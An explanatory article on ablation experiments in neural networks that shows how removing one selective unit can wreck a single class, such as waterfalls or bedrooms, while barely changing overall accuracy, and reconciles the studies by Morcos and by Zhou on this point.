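# Why removing one selective unit can destroy a class, an object or a behavior while selectivity seems not to matter overall

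## What is a selective unit, and what does removing it test?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple computing elements called units. A selective unit responds strongly to one kind of input and weakly to the rest. Researchers often test what a selective unit contributes by switching it off and seeing what goes wrong, but their results seem to conflict. Zhou, Sun and colleagues switched off one waterfall-sensitive unit in an image classifier, and accuracy on the waterfall class fell by 50 percentage points (*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, 2018). Yet Morcos, Barrett and colleagues compared units across whole image classifiers and found that removing highly selective ones did no more damage than removing unselective ones (*On the importance of single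 directions for generalization*, 2018).

Both teams' experiments were sound. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the second finding in their own networks and argued that the two findings are compatible. Explaining how requires some definitions, because the two teams measured damage differently and "selective" has more than one meaning.

### From pixels to class scores

A unit multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The usual function in image classifiers, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs are mostly right.

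Most of the experiments on images use convolutional networks, where each unit has a small filter, a patch of weights that the network applies at every position of the image. This produces a grid of activations called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Morcos and colleagues count a whole feature map as one unit because a single filter produces all of it, and other researchers who study image networks do the same. In a language model, a unit is a single hidden neuron.

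"Hidden" means that the unit lies between the input and the final layer. The final layer holds one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. For units in the last hidden layer, the link to the scores is plain arithmetic. The score of class *k* is

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit *j*, $w_{kj}$ is the weight from that unit to class *k*, and $b_k$ is the bias for the class. Setting unit *j* to zero takes $w_{kj}a_j$ off the score of every class. Suppose the unit's activation on a bedroom photograph is 4.0 and its weight to "bedroom" is 0.5. Without the unit, the bedroom score falls by 2.0, say from 9.0 to 7.0. If "living room" stood at 7.5 and gets nothing from this unit, the photograph now gets the wrong label. If "living room" stood at 6.5, the label survives. Units further back act through several more layers,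 each with its own nonlinearity, and for them there is no such shortcut: one has to remove the unit and run the network again.

### Selective for a class or for an object

Morcos and colleagues modeled their measure of selectivity on indices from neuroscience. They ran the test images through the network and took each unit's average activation for every class, averaging over the feature map first. They then compared the highest class average, $\mu_{max}$, with the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

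$$\text{class selectivity index} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A unit that averages 4.0 on bedrooms and 1.0 on other scenes gets a selectivity score of (4.0 − 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 0.6. The score is 0 if the unit has the same average for every class and 1 if it is active for only one class. It depends only on the ratio of the two averages, so dividing all of a unit's activations by 100 doesn't change it. A threefold ratio gives 0.5 and a nineteenfold ratio gives 0.9.

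The index depends on the class labels, which the dataset's makers chose. Zhou and colleagues worked partly with Places, a collection of photographs with 365 scene labels. One unit in their network was selective for beds, which appear in both bedrooms and youth hostels. Such a unit is selective for an object that several classes share rather than for one class, but the index can hardly distinguish the two when there are many classes. Suppose a bed unit averages 4.0 on four kinds of sleeping quarters and 1.0 on the other 361 scene classes. Its mean over all classes except the top one is then about 1.02, so its index is 0.59, almost the same as that of a unit selective only for bedrooms. In a dataset with ten classes, four of them with beds, the same averages would give an index of 0.33.

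Measuring selectivity for objects requires a different procedure, which tracks where in the image a unit is active. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) marked the positions where a unit's activation was in its top 1 percent. A separate vision model marked where each of 1,825 visual concepts appeared. The score for a unit and a concept was the area where the two markings overlapped, divided by the total area they covered. One unit in a scene classifier matched airplanes with a score of 9.0 percent, although the training labels were scenes such as "runway" and "hangar" and did not include "airplane". In a different collection of photographs, a threshold on that unit's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

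Calling this unit selective for airplanes is probably safer than calling it an airplane detector. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compares selectivity measures and concludes that the units it examined are not object detectors, because even the most selective ones missed many examples of their object, responded to many images without it, or both.

Bau and colleagues found that the units that most closely matched a visual concept tended to be important to many classes, while units important to one class or none matched concepts less well. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity only for classes and stated that they had not examined selectivity for features, so their result does not by itself cover a bed unit or an airplane unit.

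### Switching units off

Ablating a unit means fixing its activation at a constant. The constant is usually zero or the unit's average activation over many inputs, the two variants given in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes the method as silencing a neuron and measuring the effect on the output. This is hard to do to a single cell in a living brain but easy in an artificial network, where the experimenter can read and set every activation.

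The choice of constant can change the result. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing feature maps at their averages did more harm than fixing them at zero, so they used zero. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the reverse in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Zeroing 12 neurons while the model answered questions about capital cities cut its margin in favor of the right answer by 27 percent. Fixing the same neurons at their averages, or giving them the values they had taken on other questions, did almost nothing. These neurons had nearly the same activation whatever the question, typically about 2.5 in magnitude with deviations of about 0.1, so zero was far outside their normal range. The damage came from removing a constant that the answer depended on, and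 Yavuz found no sign that the neurons carried information specific to cities such as Paris or Stockholm.

Group ablation means ablating several units at once. It needs a comparison with randomly chosen units, since removing enough units from any network will hurt its performance. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) found 22 neurons in a sound-recognition model that were specific to both angry and happy speech, perhaps because both are high in arousal. Zeroing all 22 lowered accuracy on those two emotions and changed accuracy on the other classes only slightly. Zeroing 22 random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the classes.

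### Measuring the damage

Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the network labels correctly. Class accuracy is that share within one class. A classifier with 365 classes has 365 class accuracies, and an ablation may lower some and slightly raise others. Zhou and colleagues summarize the effect by the maximum class accuracy drop, which is the largest loss in any single class. Their data has the same number of test images in every class, so the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the class drops.

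Bau and colleagues define class accuracy differently, as how well the network tells one class from all the others on a balanced test, where chance is 50 percent. Their scene classifier recognized ski resorts with 81.4 percent accuracy on this test. Removing the four units that mattered most to that class, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, lowered this to 64.0 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 percent. Removing those 20 units barely changed overall accuracy, which fell from 53.3 to 52.6 percent (chance is 0.27 percent). The four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. But Bau and colleagues chose them for the damage their removal caused, not for their selectivity, ranking them on training images and testing on separate ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a high selectivity score would have picked out the same units.

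Loss is a finer measure than either kind of accuracy. Classifiers convert their scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the cross-entropy loss on an image is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If an ablation lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the label is still right and accuracy doesn't change, but the loss on that image rises from about 0.11 to 0.51. Morcos and colleagues judged a unit's importance by the change in loss on the test set, so their measure can detect harm that changes no labels. But because it averages over all the classes, it is no better than overall accuracy at showing that one class has collapsed.

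### What the result of an ablation means

An ablation shows what a particular trained network loses, on the inputs tested, when a unit's output stops varying. It does not show that another network would need such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that the network learned its remaining weights with the unit present. A network trained without the unit might have reached the same accuracy by other means. They also warn that when several units do the same job, removing any one of them may change little, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the job does not matter.

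The phrase "on the inputs tested" matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that something necessary for a behavior under one set of conditions may have a substitute under another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a related point about language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If ablating some components changes a model's behavior on a set of prompts, the experiment shows an effect of the ablation on those prompts, but not yet that the behavior is located in those components alone.

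In three small language models, Yavuz overwrote 12 neurons with the values they had taken on a related, simpler question. For example, a model that had answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* then answered "Simba". Across the riddles and models, overwriting all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two smaller groups of the 12, with no neuron in common, could each change the answer alone. A demonstration with only one of those groups would have been accurate, but it would have suggested that no other group could change the answer.

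### Three separate questions

A single ablation can show whether removing a unit has any effect, given a measure of damage and a fair comparison. Removing the waterfall unit has an effect when the measure is class accuracy.

Testing whether selectivity predicts the effect of removal requires comparing many units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives a version of this hypothesis that an experiment could refute. If selectivity in single neurons is necessary for the best accuracy, then ablating neurons selective for curves should hurt accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The answer may depend on how damage is measured. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating class-selective units in a fully trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, reduced accuracy less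 than ablating random ones. Barrett and colleagues instead measured the largest drop in accuracy on any one class. More selective units tended to cause larger drops, but the correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) tested the link in a model that reconstructs images, and found that restoring neurons selective for speckle, a grainy kind of image noise, did not improve the reconstruction.

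Ablation cannot show whether a network needs selective units at all, because it starts from a network that has already learned whatever selectivity it has. To find out, researchers have to train new networks with selectivity kept low from the start and then check how well those networks classify.

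## What did the study that found selectivity unimportant measure?

Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind started by asking why some networks label new images well while others only memorize their training images. They reasoned that a network that memorizes has to use more of its capacity, so damage to a randomly chosen unit is more likely to disturb something the network needs. Most of their experiments test that idea. The comparison of selective with unselective units comes last, and it measures damage in a different way.

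### Networks that memorize are easier to break

To force networks to memorize, the team shuffled some of the training labels. If a photograph of a frog is labeled "truck", no general rule will produce that label, so the network has to memorize the photograph. They used three networks: a perceptron (a plain network without filters) with two hidden layers, for MNIST's handwritten digits; an 11-layer convolutional network, for CIFAR-10; and ResNet-50, for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set more and more units to zero, in random order, and tracked accuracy on the training images. In the two convolutional networks, they removed feature maps only from the last three layers.

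Networks with shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner, although the curves did not always line up by how many labels the team had shuffled. Correctly labeled data gave a similar picture. Of 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and the same data, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks, trained with 96 different settings, resistance to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. (A rank correlation compares the order of items in two lists. It is 1 if the orders agree, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they have no consistent relation.)

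The team removed units at random in these tests, so the results do not concern selective units in particular. Selectivity came up when the team compared networks trained with and without batch normalization, a method that rescales each unit's values to a standard average and spread over every batch of images. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were much more resistant to ablation, and their feature maps were less selective. This led Morcos and colleagues to ask whether highly selective feature maps help a network. However, batch normalization also changes much else in training, so the comparison cannot show that lower selectivity caused the greater resistance.

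Batch normalization also raised the feature maps' mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. A more selective unit can carry less information. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for one class and off for the other nine has a selectivity index of 1 but carries only 0.47 bits, because it is usually off, which leaves nine classes possible. A unit that is on for five of the ten classes has an index of 0.38 and carries a full bit. Batch normalization seems to favor units of this second type, which are informative about several classes at once.

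### Selectivity against damage

The team ran the selectivity experiment on networks trained on correct labels. For each unit, they recorded its class selectivity index and the change in test loss over all classes together when they set that unit alone to zero. The perceptron had 128 units in each hidden layer, and the CIFAR-10 network had 2,816 feature maps in its 11 layers.

In the perceptron, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. Squaring it gives 0.009, so one ranking accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in the other. Many highly selective units made almost no difference when ablated. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for nearly all of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, too, removing highly selective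 feature maps did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

The selectivity index might predict a unit's importance poorly only because it is a poor measure. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that it gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class. They repeated the analysis with mutual information, which does count such information, and found that it was also generally a poor predictor, although it had some relationship with importance in the very first and last layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

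They also compared selectivity with the sum of the absolute weights in a unit's filter. Researchers who shrink networks by deleting units had already found that this sum predicts well how much damage a deletion does. The sum was uncorrelated with selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated with it in the CIFAR-10 network. This is weaker evidence than the direct comparison, because two quantities can each predict part of the damage without being correlated with each other. But it makes clear that the team thought some units mattered more than others and that this could be predicted, though they found class selectivity to be the wrong predictor.

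### What a correlation near zero allows

Selective units can be important even when selectivity and importance are uncorrelated across units. In the following example of eight invented units, the correlation between the two columns is exactly zero.

| Unit | Class selectivity index | Rise in loss when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.06 |
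| E | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| G | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| H | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Unit A is the most selective of the eight, and removing it raises the loss most. All the selective units (A to D) contribute something, but on average no more than the others (E to H). The mean rise in loss is 0.045 for both groups. The selectivity column therefore wouldn't help someone choose four units to protect, even though unit A is important.

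Each figure in the last column is also an average over all classes. With ten equally common classes, unit A's 0.08 could come from a rise of 0.08 in every class, or from a rise of 0.8 in one class and none in the other nine. The correlation would be the same in both cases.

### Pooling the layers

A correlation over a whole network can also mislead because layers differ. In the networks of Morcos and colleagues, selectivity rose with depth, while ablations in early layers did more damage than ablations in later ones. These two trends are enough to produce a negative correlation even if selective units matter more within every layer. Six more invented units illustrate this:

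| Layer | Class selectivity index | Rise in loss when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Early | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Early | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Late | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Late | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Late | 0.8 | 0.03 |

Within each layer the rank correlation is a perfect 1. Over all six units it is −0.54.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, argued that this happens in real networks and identified it as Simpson's paradox. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, on a similar set of clothing images and on CIFAR-10, then removed progressively larger groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons by mutual information and by a selectivity measure based on KL divergence, which is high when a neuron's activations for some class differ strongly from its activations in general. When they ranked all the neurons of an MNIST network together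 and removed the least informative first, accuracy fell faster than under random removal. But most of those neurons were in the first layer, which extracts general features that the second layer needs.

Ranking the neurons within one layer at a time mostly reversed the result. Removing the most informative or most selective neurons generally did more harm than removing random ones. In one layer of 250 neurons, only about 70 were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify at all, while removing all the others in the layer left its performance about the same. This result is fairly easy to get with any measure of importance, though, because a neuron that is never active scores zero for selectivity and does no damage when removed.

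Pooling probably explains part of the −0.428, but it can't explain all of it. Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer separately, without pooling, and did not find that selective units were more important. The relationship was negative in the early layers and absent in the later ones. Their convolutional networks also used batch normalization. Amjad and colleagues did not test any convolutional networks, and their results with batch normalization were inconclusive even within layers.

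Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) provide more evidence from single layers in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*. They removed units one at a time from two fully connected layers near the output of both AlexNet and VGG-19, image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Each layer had 4,096 units. In the first of these layers the rank correlation between selectivity and the change in loss was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19. In the second it was −0.09 and −0.10. Nearly all the convolutional layers also had negative correlations.

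Leavitt and Morcos count this as a replication, and the main finding did replicate. But Morcos and colleagues found the negative relationship mainly in early layers, whereas Kanda and colleagues also found it close to the output. Kanda and colleagues tentatively attribute this difference to architecture or training. Their "non-selective" units were also fairly selective by ordinary standards. The median selectivity index in the two AlexNet layers was about 0.9, and their example of a non-selective unit scored 0.71, meaning it responded about six times as strongly to its top category as to the rest.

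Amjad and colleagues found a positive relationship within fully connected layers, while Kanda and colleagues found a negative one. This may be partly because Amjad and colleagues removed groups of units rather than single units. The number of classes may also matter. A unit that helps only one class affects a tenth of the test images in MNIST but a thousandth of them in ImageNet, so the same benefit to its class changes the average loss a hundred times less in ImageNet.

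The importance of selectivity also depends on depth. In ResNet-50, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* found selective feature maps less important than random ones only in the first three of the network's four main stages. In the last stage, removing the most selective feature maps first did more harm than removing random ones. One would expect selectivity to matter there, since that stage feeds the layer that computes the class scores.

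### The measurement and the stronger readings

Morcos and colleagues found that, in three image classifiers, a unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to how much the average loss rose when that unit was removed. In their discussion, they went further than these results and suggested that highly selective units "may actually be harmful" to performance, and that methods that try to understand networks through such units "may be misleading". Zhou and colleagues set out to answer these two suggestions more than the correlations.

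A unit is harmful in the plain sense only if the network does better without it, which a negative correlation doesn't establish. If every selective unit helped a little and every unselective unit helped a lot, the correlation would be strongly negative and no unit would be harmful. Kanda and colleagues have more direct evidence. In the first of AlexNet's two layers, they found that removing any one of 597 units with above-median selectivity, about 29 percent of such units, lowered the average loss. The improvements were tiny and came from other categories, since the loss on the unit's own category typically rose. Yet when they removed many units at once, accuracy held up best if the remaining units were a mixture of selective and less selective ones.

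Whether studying selective units is misleading depends on what researchers want to learn. Ablating a unit does not test whether they have accurately described what it responds to. Researchers who describe a few clear-cut units and assume that those units account for most of the network's performance would be misled, and the experiments are good evidence against that assumption.

DeepMind's public summary, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), put the point more broadly. It described "cat neurons", which are active only for images of cats, as no more important than "confusing" neurons with no obvious preference. It used "interpretable" and "selective" almost interchangeably, and its examples of interpretable neurons included ones for sentiment and for parentheses. The experiments, however, covered only selectivity for image classes. A unit that responds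 to beds, for example, is easy to interpret but could rank among the less selective units in the comparison.

Morcos and colleagues were more careful in the paper itself, where they left open whether their results extend to selectivity for features. The results do not seem to extend to at least one simple feature, the orientation of edges. Leavitt and Morcos describe an experiment by Ukita (2018) in which removing highly orientation-selective units from convolutional networks lowered accuracy more than removing units with little orientation selectivity. Amjad and colleagues add that this difference appeared in the shallow layers, while removing units from deeper layers had little overall effect.

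## How can removing one unit ruin one class and barely change overall accuracy?

Morcos and colleagues measured damage as an average over all classes, which can hide the collapse of one. The same goes for overall accuracy, which with equal class sizes falls by the mean of the class drops:

$$d_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k$$

where *K* is the number of classes and $d_k$ is the drop in class *k*, negative if the class improves. Suppose removing a unit costs one class 50 points and leaves the other 364 as they were. Overall accuracy then falls by 50/365, or 0.14 points. Even a class that went from 100 percent to zero would lower it by only 0.27 points. With ten classes instead of 365, the same 50-point loss would take 5 points off overall accuracy, which anyone would notice.

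### A bed unit and a waterfall unit

Zhou and colleagues examined each class separately. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, on both ImageNet and Places. They then set one unit at a time to zero and tested the network on images it had not seen in training. The Places test set had 200 photographs in each of 365 scene classes, or 73,000 in total.

Removing the bed unit, which is in the last of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6 to 50.4 percent. But accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The table compares these losses with the 50-point loss from removing the waterfall unit, and gives each as a number of photographs and as a share of the overall drop.

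| Unit removed | Class | Drop in class accuracy (points) | Net loss of correct labels, out of 200 | Contribution to overall drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall unit | Waterfall | 50 | 100 | 0.14 |
| Bed unit | Youth hostel | 23 | 46 | 0.06 |
| Bed unit | Bedroom | 15 | 30 | 0.04 |

Youth hostels and bedrooms together account for roughly half of the 0.2 points that the network lost without its bed unit. The rest is the sum of smaller losses and gains in other classes.

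Such losses were common in that layer. For more than half of its units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. The classes that lost accuracy also tended to match what the unit responded to. Removing the waterfall unit lowered accuracy on fountains and hot springs as well as waterfalls. In the version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background mattered most for recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common as objects but often carry such signs.

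### Narrow units and broad units

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of units. In a hypothetical network with 365 classes, suppose removing unit N lowers accuracy on one class by 40 points and leaves the others unchanged, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on every class by half a point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.11 points without N and by 0.5 points without B, so B looks nearly five times as important. By maximum class accuracy drop, N is 80 times as important as B. If selective units are mostly like N and unselective ones mostly like B, then removing a selective unit will usually reduce overall accuracy less than removing an unselective one, but cause a larger maximum class accuracy drop.

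Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in AlexNet trained on Places. Removing more selective units tended to do slightly less damage to overall accuracy, as in the earlier study, but more damage to the worst-hit class. They report a positive correlation between selectivity and the overall accuracy drop, and a negative one between selectivity and the maximum class accuracy drop. The researchers evidently plotted drops as negative numbers, since their interpretation of the plots only makes sense that way. A 50-point loss is therefore −50, and a negative correlation means that removing more selective units does more harm, not less.

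Zhou and colleagues compared selectivity with three other attributes of a unit. The correlation between a unit's activation and the probability the network gives to a class behaved much like selectivity. Removing units that overlapped more with visual concepts, such as beds, also tended to cause larger maximum drops, but the relationship was weaker. They suggest that units matching a concept spread their contribution over many classes, as the bed unit does over several kinds of sleeping quarters. Of the four attributes, only the sum of a unit's absolute weights was associated with greater damage on both measures, which may be why it works well for choosing units to delete when shrinking a network.

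The paper's abstract describes selectivity as a good predictor of damage to single classes, but Barrett and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.22 between selectivity and the largest class drop in their own networks. A further test by Zhou and colleagues better shows how well selectivity can predict this damage. They trained AlexNet on Places five times from different random starting weights. On three of the networks, they fitted a simple statistical model to predict which class would lose the most accuracy if a unit were removed, based on the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On the other two networks, the prediction was right for 38.1 percent of units, compared with 0.27 percent for random guessing. Concept overlap did about as well, at 38.7 percent, a difference of three units out of the 512 in the two networks' last convolutional layers.

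The prediction was still wrong for about six units in ten, perhaps partly because of how the target was defined. If removing a unit has no strong effect on any class, one class will still be the worst affected, but which one will depend largely on chance.

### Why some classes improve

Some classes do slightly better after an ablation. For example, suppose a photograph of a hotel room scores 9.0 for "bedroom" and 8.5 for "hotel room", so the network labels it wrongly. Removing the bed unit lowers the bedroom score by 2.0 and the hotel room score by 1.0. The scores are now 7.0 and 7.5, so the network labels the photograph correctly and its accuracy on the hotel room class rises.

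Zhou and colleagues checked the classes that improved and found no meaningful relation to what the unit responded to. Most of these gains therefore probably came from photographs near the border between two labels, which any disturbance could have tipped either way, rather than from removing a bed unit that had been causing errors about beds. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports gains, in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Some of its units mattered to most digits and others only to particular ones, and accuracy on some digits rose even when overall accuracy fell.

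Overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. The best measurements come from language models compressed by storing their weights at lower precision or deleting parts of them. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 points, but 5 percent or more of the answers often flipped.

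Many wrong answers become right, even though a random change on a four-option question should do more harm than good because three of the options are wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain that the gap in probability between the model's top two options was smaller for wrong answers, and a small gap is easier to overturn. In one compressed version of Llama2-70b, a language model from Meta, 13.2 percent of the wrong answers on a general knowledge test changed, against 5.0 percent of the right ones.

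### Could the largest drop be luck?

Flips create a problem for the maximum class accuracy drop because it is the worst of 365 results, and the worst of many results looks bad even when only chance is involved. If 365 people each toss a fair coin 200 times, someone will get far fewer heads than expected.

One can estimate how large the effect of chance would be. Suppose that removing a unit does nothing specific to any class and simply flips a share *f* of the predictions at random, half of them from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Overall accuracy stays the same on average. In a class with *n* test images, the change in accuracy has a standard deviation of

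$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

With *f* = 5 percent and the 200 images per class in Places, the standard deviation for one class is 1.6 points, so most classes would move by less than 2 points. But the largest drop among the 365 classes would typically be about 2.9 standard deviations, or close to 5 points, by chance alone. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and only 50 test images per class, the standard deviation is 3.2 points and the largest drop would typically be about 10.

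The 5 percent figure is an assumption, and probably a high one, because compression disturbs an entire model while an ablation removes one unit. But Dutta and colleagues found more flips on harder tasks, and choosing among 365 kinds of scene is hard for a network that gets only half of them right. Counting the flips directly would be better. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models that choose among options, does this and also reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes to measure how many answers flip without compression.

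The main results on Places are well above chance. The losses of 15, 23 and 50 points are about three, five and ten times the largest drop that random flips would produce. The finding that more than half of the units in the last layer each lower some class's accuracy by more than 10 points when removed also holds up. By chance, the largest drop among all 256 units and 365 classes, more than 93,000 results, would be only about 7 points. For random flips to make 10 points a typical maximum, about 23 percent of all predictions would have to flip each time a unit is removed. On ImageNet, however, a largest drop of 10 points means little, because it amounts to only five photographs out of 50.

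The calculation assumes that every photograph is equally likely to flip, independently of the others, and neither assumption is quite true. Classes with close rivals, such as bedrooms and hotel rooms, have more photographs near a border, so their accuracy would change more. Random flips might therefore damage a fragile class badly, but they wouldn't explain why removing the unit that responds to waterfalls damages waterfalls, fountains and hot springs in particular.

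Chance probably doesn't explain the link between selectivity and damage to single classes either. Removing a unit that is active on most images can flip more predictions than removing one that is active on a few. With more flips, the largest accuracy drop in any one class would tend to be larger by chance, so unselective units should show the larger maximum drops. Zhou and colleagues found larger maximum drops for selective units instead.

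Luck can still exaggerate the size of an effect. If researchers pick the worst-hit class on a set of images and then report its loss on the same images, the figure includes any bad luck that made that class look worst. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists this as circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the class on one set of images and measuring its loss on another. If removing a unit had no real effect, a maximum drop of 5 points on the first set would shrink to about zero on the second. The maximum drops that Zhou and colleagues report appear to come from a single set of images, so they are probably a little too large, but the drop for the waterfall class would still be large after a correction of a few points.

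### Comparing units with random directions

Zhou and colleagues also ran a control experiment that does not require assuming a rate of flips. They treated the activations of a layer's units as the coordinates of a point, with one axis for each unit, and rotated the axes at random so that each new axis mixed all the units. Rotating back restores the original activations exactly, so the rotation alone changes no predictions. For each new axis in turn, they set its coordinate to zero, rotated back, and measured the damage.

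This comparison is fair in two respects. Both tests use the same classes and photographs, so removing a random axis has as many chances to badly damage some class as removing a unit does. Both also remove the same amount on average, because a rotation preserves length, so the squares of the coordinates have the same sum before and after it.

In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last stage of ResNet18, removing units caused larger maximum class drops than removing random axes. Removing units also lowered overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that the researchers enlarged the scale a thousandfold to make it visible. Class-specific information was therefore more concentrated in single units than it would be if units were just arbitrary directions in activation space. Removing a random axis might change fewer predictions than removing a unit, which would slightly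 reduce the maximum class drop, so the control does not eliminate the effect of chance entirely. But the control makes the difference hard to explain by the number of classes alone.

The most thorough way to rule out luck is to train many networks and check whether the same classes lose accuracy each time. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) did this in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* for pruning, which deletes individual weights rather than units. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned copies. For each class, they tested whether accuracy relative to the network's average had shifted by more than the variation between copies could explain.

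| Weights removed | Overall accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant shift, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – |
| 30% | 76.46 | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87 | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02 | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60 | 637 |

Hooker and colleagues used a significance threshold that about one class in twenty would pass by chance, or 50 out of 1,000. The 68 classes that passed at the lightest level of pruning are therefore not many more than expected by chance. At 70 percent pruning, 372 classes passed, even though overall accuracy had fallen by less than 2 points. Some classes lost accuracy relative to the average and others gained, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain. They conclude that pruning harms a small subset of classes while overall accuracy stays about the same.

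Unlike ablation, the pruning took place gradually during training, so the result shows that damage can stay concentrated even when the remaining weights have time to adjust. Such damage need not mean that the missing parts were specialized for the damaged classes. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) found that in small networks that detect intrusions into connected devices, most of the damage to particular classes came from the method used to prune each layer and could be avoided. It does not dispute the results for large image networks.

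### Training can spread the damage out

Training also affects how much a class depends on one unit. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet on Places with batch normalization in all five convolutional layers. Its overall accuracy was similar to the original's, but the maximum class drops were smaller throughout. This fits the finding by Morcos and colleagues that batch normalization makes units less selective and networks harder to damage. But batch normalization cannot explain why the two studies differ, because Zhou and colleagues found both the small overall drops and the large class drops in an AlexNet without it.

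Dropout had a stronger effect. It switches off randomly chosen units for each batch of training images, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. When half of the last convolutional layer's units were switched off at a time during training, the maximum class drops in that layer were much smaller. Far fewer of its units matched a visual concept, and overall accuracy was 2 points lower. In the layer before it, where the researchers had not applied dropout, the maximum drops increased. They describe this as compensation. The specialization seems to have moved to a layer where the network could still rely on single units.

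### Removing several units at once

A class may depend on a small group of units even when no single unit is indispensable to it. For each class, Zhou and colleagues ran a greedy search, repeatedly removing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class. Average class accuracy started at about 50 percent and fell by about 28 percentage points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing units in random order made almost no difference.

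Chance can inflate the measured damage more in this experiment than in the single ablations. At every step, the search picks the most damaging of about 256 candidates, apparently using the same photographs that measure the damage. If each removal flipped a new 5 percent of predictions at random, the unluckiest candidate would lower the class's accuracy by about 4.5 points per step, or over 20 points in five steps, even if none of the units were specialized. This is an extreme case, because a class has a limited number of borderline photographs and most removals surely flip fewer than 5 percent of predictions. But comparing the results with random sequences doesn't control for this effect, because those sequences involve no search.

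Bau and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments on a classifier called VGG-16 by ranking units on one set of images and measuring the damage on another, with 100 images per class. Removing the top 20 of the layer's 512 units still reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 53.5 percent, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

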